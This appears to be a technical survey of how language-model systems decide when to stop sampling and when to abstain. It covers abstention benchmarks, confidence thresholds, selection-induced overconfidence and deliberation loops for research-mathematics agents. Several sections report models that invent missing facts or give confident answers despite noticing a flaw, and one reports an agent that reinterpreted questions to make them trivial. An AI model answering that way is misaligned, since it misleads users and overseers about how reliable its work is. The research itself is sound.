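In Wan and colleagues' mathematics tests, stopping on agreement reduced accuracy little, if at all. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops when the votes so far suggest that the leading answer will stay ahead, used 4 to 6 samples on average. Its accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of a 16-sample vote for both LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.8 points higher for Grok-3-mini. For the two weaker models, LLaMA and Qwen, however, even the 16-sample vote was about 5 points less accurate than best-of-32 with the reward model from the BEACON table.

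## Failure to abstain

A system that stops reasoning at the right moment may still have no good answer. Abstention means declining to answer because the question is unanswerable or the system's confidence is too low. A system can abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out a flaw in the question or asking for a missing detail.

### Three reasons to decline

Some questions have no known answer, such as whether an unproven conjecture is true, and more detail from the user would not change that. Others lack information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg/kg without saying what the dog weighs. Still others are complete and have a known answer, but the model hasn't learned it.

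The system should say that the conjecture is open, and it should ask for the dog's weight. If the model doesn't know the answer, more samples, a tool or a stronger model may find it, so declining makes sense only when the answer isn't worth the extra resources. Extra reasoning can reveal that the dog's weight is missing, but it can't supply the weight.

Candidates may disagree because the question is hard or because each one assumes a different weight for the dog, and the candidates alone may not show which. Agreement doesn't reliably show that the question gives the weight either, since candidates that share errors may all assume the same one.

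### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

A system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. If there is no penalty, it should always answer. The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 80% for c = 4 and about 95% for c = 20. This is also why Stroebl and colleagues found that making zero attempts could be best when wrong programs carried a high penalty.

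Declining can also hurt the user, for example by making them wait for an expert. If the penalty for declining is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and a = 1, it is 60% instead of 80%.

The probability p has to account for the chance that the question is flawed. Suppose a model is right on 95% of complete questions, but 20% of the questions it receives lack information and it can't tell which. Its answers are right only 76% of the time. With c = 4, it should decline to answer, even though its score on a test of complete questions would be high enough to justify answering.

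### How selection removes abstentions

Plain best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate, however low that score is. It can abstain only if one of the candidates declines to answer and the evaluator ranks that candidate first. Many evaluators probably won't rank it first, because developers usually build them to compare answers.

Suppose each sample independently declines with probability 0.3 and the evaluator ranks any definite answer above declining. The system then declines only if all N candidates do, which has probability 0.3^N, or 9% for two candidates and 0.8% for four. If the evaluator instead ranked declining above any answer, the system would decline whenever at least one candidate did, which happens 76% of the time with four candidates. In both cases, how often the system answers depends on N, even though the question is the same.

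Majority voting can preserve abstentions if it counts every refusal as the same answer. Refusals with 30% of the votes win if the other 70% are split among many answers, but they lose to a single wrong answer with 40%. Sampling until a verifier accepts an answer is riskier, because on an unanswerable question it can end only when a wrong answer passes or the compute budget runs out.

A better procedure picks the best definite answer and gives it only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the threshold. But selection inflates that estimate. Suppose every candidate has a 40% chance of being right, and the evaluator's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a threshold of 50%, the system should always decline. But it answers whenever the highest estimate exceeds 50%, which happens 16% of the time with one candidate, 50% with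 four and 94% with sixteen. A developer therefore needs to calibrate the estimates on answers selected from the same number of candidates as the system will use.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing context or unclear intent, and others have answers that are subjective or may have changed since the model was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

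Twenty models were tested on abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. Size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining. They were worse even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 answered more accurately than its counterpart. They often invented the missing context, and they gave definite final answers despite expressing more uncertainty in their reasoning.

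This comparison is between models with different weights, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning by one model has the same effect. The researchers tested this separately by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. As the budget grew, accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention recall stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort settings.

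Some of that fall could be harmless. A model interrupted after 512 tokens may say it doesn't know because it hasn't finished reasoning, without having noticed any flaw in the question. More reasoning would remove such an abstention and lower recall. Checking the reasons models give for declining would show whether this happens.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did check those reasons in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In others, it kept returning to the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information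 was missing.

The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, models often gave the right reason. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could also separate answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

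These tests don't fully support the claim that models "err knowingly". The request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable, which is most of what the model had to discover. Interrupting an attempt many times also gives the model many chances to abstain by luck, and a classifier can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Abstentions without the hint that the problem was unanswerable are better evidence that models sometimes detect the flaw and answer anyway.

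Liu and colleagues used this to build a remedy that monitors the activations for signs that a problem is unanswerable and intervenes to encourage the model to abstain. The table compares it with Dynasor, which stops reasoning early when trial answers are stable. The last column gives accuracy on answerable problems with no intervention, with Dynasor and with the remedy.

| Model | Abstention, no intervention | Dynasor | Monitoring and intervention | Accuracy on answerable problems |
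|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% / 55.3% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 56.3% | 73.9% | 69.7% / 62.7% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 51.2% | 74.3% | 70.4% / 66.2% / 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 65.6% | 75.3% | 60.9% / 60.3% / 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% / 63.4% / 65.0% |

Dynasor wasn't designed for unanswerable questions, but it raised abstention in all five models just by ending the reasoning sooner. This agrees with the budget test in AbstentionBench. Most of the added abstentions were also correctly explained. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of problems on which the model abstained rose by 35 points, and the share on which it abstained and correctly explained why rose by 27. So unfinished reasoning can explain only some of the abstentions that disappear when a model reasons for longer.

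A much easier remedy is a system prompt that describes when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it raised abstention recall in both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more needless refusals. However, the five models Liu and colleagues tested already had such an instruction, and without further intervention three of them abstained on fewer than 40% of the problems.

### Training a model to stop and decline

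*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models usually identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In a small study with 83 people, response times did not clearly differ between the two kinds of question.

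The team then trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using a reward that discourages reasoning after that point. If a chain has n sentences and sentence k is the first to identify missing information, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that identifies the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models generally mentioned it at about the same point as before or earlier.

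Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 points (the abstract gives a gain of 14.7%), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A plain length penalty shortened the reasoning much more but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

The gain in abstention doesn't depend on efficient reasoning alone. A reward for accuracy with no efficiency term also improved abstention significantly, although it shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and rewarding the model for declining them seems to account for much of the improvement. The efficiency term clearly saved tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same judge model to grade answers during training and testing, so a different judge would better test the size of the gain.

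Training can fail to teach abstention if the model never abstains during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a reward in which a stricter threshold for answering lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If every response in the group is an answer, the threshold cancels out, and the model learns nothing about when to decline. The paper's reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive, and it does not establish that this cancellation was the cause.

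### More computation can help on answerable questions

Other evidence favours longer reasoning. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with exact reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. When the budget ran out, the system calculated the probability the model assigned to its answer tokens. It gave the answer only if this confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

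With larger compute budgets, DeepSeek-R1-32B found more correct answers and became more confident in them. At a 0.95 confidence threshold, a small budget produced few but very accurate answers. A larger budget produced more correct answers, but accuracy among the answers given sometimes fell because the system attempted more questions. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, both models scored much better by answering only above the 0.95 threshold than by answering everything. The two models had scored about equally when there was no penalty for mistakes, but with this penalty and threshold, DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better at large budgets.

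These results are compatible with AbstentionBench because every AIME problem has an answer. The only reason to decline is that the model hasn't found the answer, and more reasoning can both produce it and give grounds for confidence in it. The unanswerable problems in AbstentionBench's budget test had no right answer, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to assume whatever was missing and work out a definite answer from that assumption.

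Jurayj and colleagues used software to withhold answers when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, while AbstentionBench tested whether the model declined in its own words. A threshold might catch some of the invented answers, but it could miss others if the model is confident in the calculation it based on a false assumption. Applying the same threshold to a mix of complete and incomplete problems would show which happens more often.

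Token probabilities can be misleading outside this test. A model can give an answer's tokens a probability of 0.95 without being right 95% of the time. Answer length can also distort the comparison. Every AIME answer has three digits, but on other tasks longer answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens. For example, an answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of only 0.61.

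### When selection inflates confidence

Best-of-N can also make a confidence threshold useless. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) studies systems that let a model act without human approval only if its stated confidence is high enough. It proves that if the model's true chance of success is below the threshold on some tasks, the model can't always choose the most useful action, state its true chance of success and act without approval. It also says that best-of-N can degrade calibration, the match between stated confidence and the true chance of success, even with a "noiseless" verifier.

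"Noiseless" here means that the evaluator ranks candidates perfectly by their stated confidence, not that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The result also assumes that the true chance of success is fixed below the threshold whichever candidate the system selects, and that some candidates state a confidence above the threshold.

Suppose a system answers only when its stated confidence is at least 70%. Each candidate answer has a 40% chance of being right, and its stated confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. A single candidate clears the threshold 30% of the time. The most confident of 16 candidates clears it 99.7% of the time but is still right only 40% of the time. Among answers that clear the threshold, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the true chance of being right rises from 0.21 with one candidate to 0.30 with 16. It approaches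 0.36 as the number of candidates grows, because the selected answer's stated confidence approaches 100%.

The weaker result is that selection makes this gap at least as large as it is for a single candidate. It requires only that the evaluator never prefers the less confident of two candidates above the threshold and never produces ties. Neither result covers an ordinary verifier that finds a correct answer among wrong ones. Selecting with such a verifier raises the true chance of success, so higher confidence may be justified. Lovén and colleagues also note that an evaluator that penalises overconfidence doesn't necessarily make calibration worse.

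Their main experiment supports a narrower claim than the theorem. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 tasks and measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The selector used the answer key to favour well-calibrated candidates, and in some runs also gave a bonus for clearing the threshold.

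| Selection | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 0.55 |
| Best-of-32, no bonus | 0.27 |
| Best-of-32, largest bonus | 0.39 |

These scores are derived from the changes that the paper reports. The bonus made the calibration of best-of-32 selection 41% worse, but it was still better than that of a single sample. A control without the answer key is closer to the theorem's evaluator. It picked the candidate with the most extreme confidence, which averaged 0.96, and its Brier score was about 0.60, slightly worse than a single sample's.

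Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is an enforced commitment, fixed in advance, under which the model reports its true chance of success and hands tasks below a threshold to a competent delegate, such as a person. The other is to get the confidence estimate from a separate critic that is rewarded in training for calibration and not for getting an answer approved. This removes the reward for inflated estimates, but the critic can still be wrong. Choosing the highest of many critic scores would also bring back inflated estimates, so the critic needs to be calibrated on the answers that the system finally selects.

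### Deciding whether to answer after sampling

Developers can train a selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found that a learned selector answered more trivia questions, and got a smaller share of them wrong, than the methods it was compared with, which used the same candidates. Such a selector is useful when the model may not know the answer, but this result doesn't show that it would recognise a question with missing information.

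*BARS* (2026) draws candidates one at a time and can refuse to answer when the evidence so far suggests that a question is too difficult to settle within the budget. It aims to identify the most common answer, so it can avoid guessing when the votes are split. It doesn't help when most candidates share a false assumption, because their agreement makes the question look easy.

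## Designing a deliberation loop against these failures

A deliberation loop is the procedure that generates, evaluates and revises candidates, stops, and then answers or abstains. Each remedy addresses only one or two failures. Capping N, for example, does not help when a question has no answer. The following loop combines the remedies.

1. Test whether the question is answerable. A separate call reads the question before anyone tries to solve it and lists missing facts and false premises. If it finds any, the system asks the user. This comes first because a model that has begun to solve a problem may invent whatever is missing.
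2. Sample in small batches, such as five candidates at a time, with a reasoning budget that the developer has tested. The budget guards against overthinking, and the batches let the system stop early on easy questions.
3. Group equivalent answers. "0.5" and "1/2" count as one answer, and so do all refusals. If the system ranks groups by size, a single overrated or padded candidate can't win by itself, which guards against reward hacking by selection and verbosity bias.
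4. Check the leading answer with evidence the generator did not produce, such as an executed program or a source document. This guards against mistakes that the candidates share. If the system revises an answer after a failed check, a held-out evaluator should make the final decision, because the revisions may overfit the check.
5. Stop by the value of another sample. The system draws another batch only if the batch could improve its decision by enough to justify the cost.
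6. Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold that the cost of a wrong answer implies. The estimate has to allow for false positives, since some wrong answers will have passed the check.

Several designs already contain parts of this loop. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's calibrated stated confidence to decide after each batch whether to continue. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) groups equivalent answers and then weighs the groups by verifier score.

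The independent check is the hardest part to build. *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, uses separate agents as prover and verifier because a shared context led to circular reasoning. In one configuration, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. But the same model can still repeat its mistakes in a separate conversation. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) provides stronger evidence by translating an informally checked proof into Lean. When a solution can't be checked formally, the system can at least expose hidden assumptions. In *Theoria* (2026), a second agent rewrites the solution so that every premise appears before the step that uses it, and the system declines to answer if the rewritten solution can't pass its judges.

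A weak check does more damage when later work builds on earlier answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how false lemmas accumulate in the shared store of facts and ruin a large run. It recommends using extra computation for the verifier too, and choosing the verifier that rejects the most invalid solutions while keeping the rate at which it rejects valid ones below a fixed limit.

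### A thousand constructed questions

Suppose a system is given 1,000 questions and scores +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On 500 easy questions, each sample has a 90% chance of being right. On 300 misleading questions with two possible answers, each sample has a 30% chance of being right. The remaining 200 questions are unanswerable, and 30% of samples on them are abstentions, while the rest are made-up answers that rarely match each other.

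The table gives average results for four procedures, with rounded counts. The forced vote ignores refusals and always returns the most common answer. The check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 540 | 400 | 60 | −260 |
| Forced vote of 25 | 505 | 495 | 0 | −484 |
| Answer only if 20 of 25 samples agree | 483 | 58 | 459 | +367 |
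| The same, plus an independent check | 435 | 12 | 553 | +412 |

The forced vote uses 25 times as much computation as a single sample and scores worse because it gets nearly every misleading question wrong and never declines to answer.

Requiring 80% agreement raises the score by 851 points. Misleading questions add about 468 and unanswerable ones 400, while the easy questions lose 17 because some get fewer than 20 matching votes. Counting refusals as votes would by itself have raised the forced vote's score to about −84, because refusals would outnumber any single invented answer on the unanswerable questions.

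With a penalty of 2, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Averaged over the whole mix, answers with at least 20 votes are right 89% of the time, and 97% of the time if they also pass the check. But on a misleading question, an answer with 20 votes is almost always wrong.

### Which assumptions produce the gains

Changing one assumption at a time can remove most of the gain.

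| Changed assumption | Agreement rule | Agreement and check |
|---|---|---|
| None | +367 | +412 |
| Samples are right on misleading questions 15% of the time, not 30% | −20 | +334 |
| Samples invent the same answer to an unanswerable question, and the vote ignores refusals | −33 | +332 |
| The check accepts 90% of wrong answers | +367 | +330 |
| Wrong answers carry no penalty | +483 | +435 |

The agreement rule works because its 80% threshold lies between the usual vote share of right answers on easy questions, about 90%, and that of wrong answers on misleading questions, about 70%. Sampling more candidates separates the two better, so the score rises to about +490 with 100 candidates. But if the wrong answer usually gets 85% on misleading questions, sampling more candidates makes it more likely to clear the threshold, and the score falls towards −100.

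The check most needs to be independent on wrong answers that most candidates share. It loses 48 points by rejecting right answers, so it lowers the score if it accepts more than about 58% of the wrong answers that reach it. A verifier might reject 80% of wrong answers overall and still accept most of the widely shared ones.

If errors carry no penalty, the two procedures without an agreement rule score highest. A single sample scores 540, the forced vote 505, the agreement rule 483, and the agreement rule with the check 435. Adding the check improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least slightly larger than the reward for a right one.

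Even the full loop almost never answers a misleading question correctly, although nearly every pool contains the right answer. The system could drop the agreement requirement and check the runner-up whenever the check rejects the leading answer. If it recognizes all the unanswerable questions, this raises the score to about +530. If it recognizes none of them, the second check gives it another chance to accept an invented answer, and the score is only about +386. Rescuing minority answers therefore works much better when the system first screens out unanswerable questions reliably.

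### Comparing candidates with one another

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested whether a model could pick out such minority answers itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidates per question and judged each one 50 times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. When the three highest-scoring candidates were within 5% of one another and disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times, focusing on where they diverged.

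The table shows how many questions the system answered correctly in a single run. The last column, calculated from the reported coverage, shows how many questions had at least one correct candidate.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote of 200 | Scores alone | Scores and comparisons | Right candidate present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
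| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Comparison helped most when the scores were too high. On MATH, the three best candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, and selecting by score alone did slightly worse than voting. A judge comparing two solutions can look for a mistake where they disagree. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) applies the same idea by training a verifier to read all the candidates together, and reports better calibration than strong baselines.

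On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The judge scored that candidate at 98% and those answering 1 at no more than 36%. Across questions with at least one right candidate, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew, the opposite of what reward hacking by selection would produce. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify.

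The judge's error rates were close to those in the constructed case. On a sample of candidates from MATH, it accepted 86% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones. On AIME, it accepted 93% and 7%. But these were ordinary candidates, not wrong answers that most samples agreed on, and the same model wrote and judged them. On hand-picked difficult cases, with a simpler prompt, GPT-4o recognized only 31% of wrong answers and o1-preview 69%. All of these models date from 2024.

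The full procedure would cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten judgments reduced this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini Flash as the judge reduced it to $12.

### Auditing the points of disagreement

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes AgentAuditor, a system that compares only the parts of solutions that differ. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with the same meaning, so that the solutions form a tree. At each fork, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better-supported reasoning. This auditor is trained on cases with known answers so that it does not simply follow the most common branch.

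Across four ways of organizing agents and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the solutions in full. The agents ran on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain shrank to about half a point with the strongest model.

On grade-school problems, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time when the majority was wrong and a minority was right, and kept the right answer 97% of the time when the majority was right. It therefore gets more answers right than majority voting if the first case is at least 4% as common as the second. On competition problems the figures were 82% and 92%, but 9 of 11 and 11 of 12 round to the same percentages, so the results may come from very few questions.

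In the constructed case, an auditor that was right on 65% of the misleading questions would still fall just short of the two-thirds threshold. The system would have to identify which audits to trust or check the chosen answer another way. Auditing also cannot help when every candidate makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no useful fork.

### Training for the selection procedure

Developers usually train a model to get each answer right in one attempt, even if the finished system will draw 64. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, change the training to suit the procedure. If the model currently has probability p of giving the right answer to a training question, and success means at least one right answer in N attempts, they multiply the usual training signal for that question by

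N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 64, a question with p = 1% keeps 72% of its usual weight, one with p = 10% keeps 0.8%, and one with p = 50% keeps almost none. Training therefore concentrates on questions that 64 attempts might still fail to solve.

They trained the small model Mistral-7B in this way on MATH. The table gives its coverage, with standard errors of about two points.

| Training target | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
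|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| N = 4 | 15.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The evidence for voting is weaker. With 64 votes, the ordinarily trained model reached 23.9% accuracy, the model trained for 64 votes reached 24.9%, and the model trained for 16 votes reached 26.2%. The model trained for 64 votes should have done best if matching the training to the procedure were the whole explanation. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that the training signal gets noisier as the target N grows, and that they may have chosen a better setting for the 16-vote model.

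### Loops in use in 2026

The most detailed reports of complete loops in use come from research mathematics. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it. Aletheia returns the solution if the verifier judges it correct, sends it to a reviser if the verifier finds minor faults, and starts again if the verifier finds a critical flaw. It can also report that it found no solution.

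In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. Both versions answered the same six and returned nothing on the other four. Experts accepted four of the six answers from one version and five from the other, though they split five to two on one of those five. Under the scoring from the constructed case, the versions earn 0 and 3 points. The team then used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each of the six problems. Most experts judged all six choices correct, which would earn 6 points, 3 more than the better version earned without human selection.

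In a final review, Gemini Deep Think withheld one proof but let through three that the experts did not accept. One of the three was based on a misreading of the question.

According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI also relied on people to choose the best of several attempts at FirstProof. It first reported six solutions but later withdrew one because of a logical flaw. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes another system, which made nine submissions. Referees appointed by the organizers accepted six of them with at most minor revisions. The nine submissions would earn 0 points in total if the other three count as wrong.

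Abstention protected Aletheia much less on open problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it on 700 conjectures from the Erdős database and used automated verification to filter the results before experts read them. Aletheia claimed solutions to 212, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Experts could grade 200 of these. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the question asked. The other 50 relied on a reinterpretation of the question that made the answer trivial.

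Those 200 answers would earn −361 points, even though the agent made no claim on about 70% of the problems. Right answers to open problems are rare, which lowers the highest accuracy an imperfect verifier can reach. The 50 trivial answers also show that, besides checking the reasoning, a person or another model has to compare the result with the question as its author meant it.

### Where the remedies conflict

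More varied candidates are often less accurate individually. In the Mistral experiment, training for a budget of 64 attempts raised coverage at that budget by 7.8 points but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.3 points. That tradeoff can help a developer who has a proof checker to identify correct attempts, but it hurts one who samples a single answer.

More varied sampling can also make an agreement rule perform worse. Suppose it raises accuracy on the misleading questions from 30% to 40% but lowers it on the easy ones from 90% to 80%. Only 62% of the easy questions then reach 20 matching votes, and the score falls from +367 to about +291. Strong models may also gain less from repeated sampling. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of questions about a large collection of documents, voting over up to four runs helped the less accurate of three recent models more, because the stronger ones already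 gave more consistent answers.

Stopping early saves samples but leaves fewer chances to detect disagreement. In the constructed case, suppose the system accepts an answer if the first five samples all agree, and otherwise draws all 25 and requires 20 matching votes. This saves 28% of the samples. But the first five samples agree on the wrong answer to a misleading question 17% of the time, and some of the other misleading questions still reach 20 wrong votes. Wrong answers rise from 58 to 87, and the score falls from +367 to +312. With the independent check, the score falls only from +412 to +404, so a system with a good check can stop much sooner.

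Abstaining reduces errors but also withholds some useful answers. The loop with the check abstains on 65 of the 500 easy questions, and its users may have to answer those themselves. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions for greater accuracy, because checking a proof takes an expert's time. A user who can quickly recognize a bad answer might prefer more answers, even if more of them are wrong.

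A stricter check can also reject sound work for not stating assumptions that specialists take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines proofs for a FirstProof problem in which mathematicians conventionally assume that certain groups are linear, although this isn't true in general. A checker not given this convention may report a flaw where specialists see none. The researchers had to add the assumption to one proof so that their checker would look for the proof's real error.

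### Testing the loop

A developer should test the loop at several budgets, because results from a single budget can mislead. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had agents vote on each action they took on websites. Success rose from 38.8% with one sample per step to 43.2% with ten, then fell by 0.2 points with twenty. The drop may be chance, but doubling the computation clearly did not help. In Google DeepMind's test of Gemini Deep Think on PhD-level exercises, the score reached about 30%, fluctuated, and later climbed to about 38%. A test that ended at the first peak would have missed the later gain.

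The curve should include independent attempts as a simpler way to use the same budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared longer sessions with independent attempts. The agents kept improving, but beyond some point a fresh session added more than extending the current one. The paper measures progress in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. It assigns independent sampling 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is the rate perfect selection would give, because the best of 10N attempts beats the best of N others ten times out of eleven. A system with an ordinary evaluator would gain less from fresh sessions.

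*Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a team of agents. The researchers gave the underlying model ten attempts, at least as many calls as the team made, and chose the best attempt with the same metric that graded the results. Even with this advantage, the model did not match the team's gains. Without this control, readers could not rule out that the gains came from extra computation alone.

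The final evaluator has to be one that took no part in the loop, and the check inside the loop must itself be tested. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent that chooses and works on open problems, writes a verifier for each problem and tests it on at least four cases with known outcomes. A new agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the software replays every attempt. Another new agent reviews the best solution without seeing the verifier, so it can't fit its judgment to the verifier's faults. The test set should also include unanswerable questions and questions on which the candidates share a mistake, because a loop that fails on these can look good if they are left out.

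Small tests will miss many real improvements. In the constructed case, the check adds an average of 45 points over 1,000 questions, with a 95% margin of about 30 in a single test. Over 100 questions, it adds about 4.5 points with a margin of 9.4, so a single test could easily make the check look harmful.

The developer should state the penalty for a wrong answer before running the test, because choosing it afterwards could make almost any of these procedures look best. A report should also give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each budget, so that readers who would set a different penalty can calculate their own scores.
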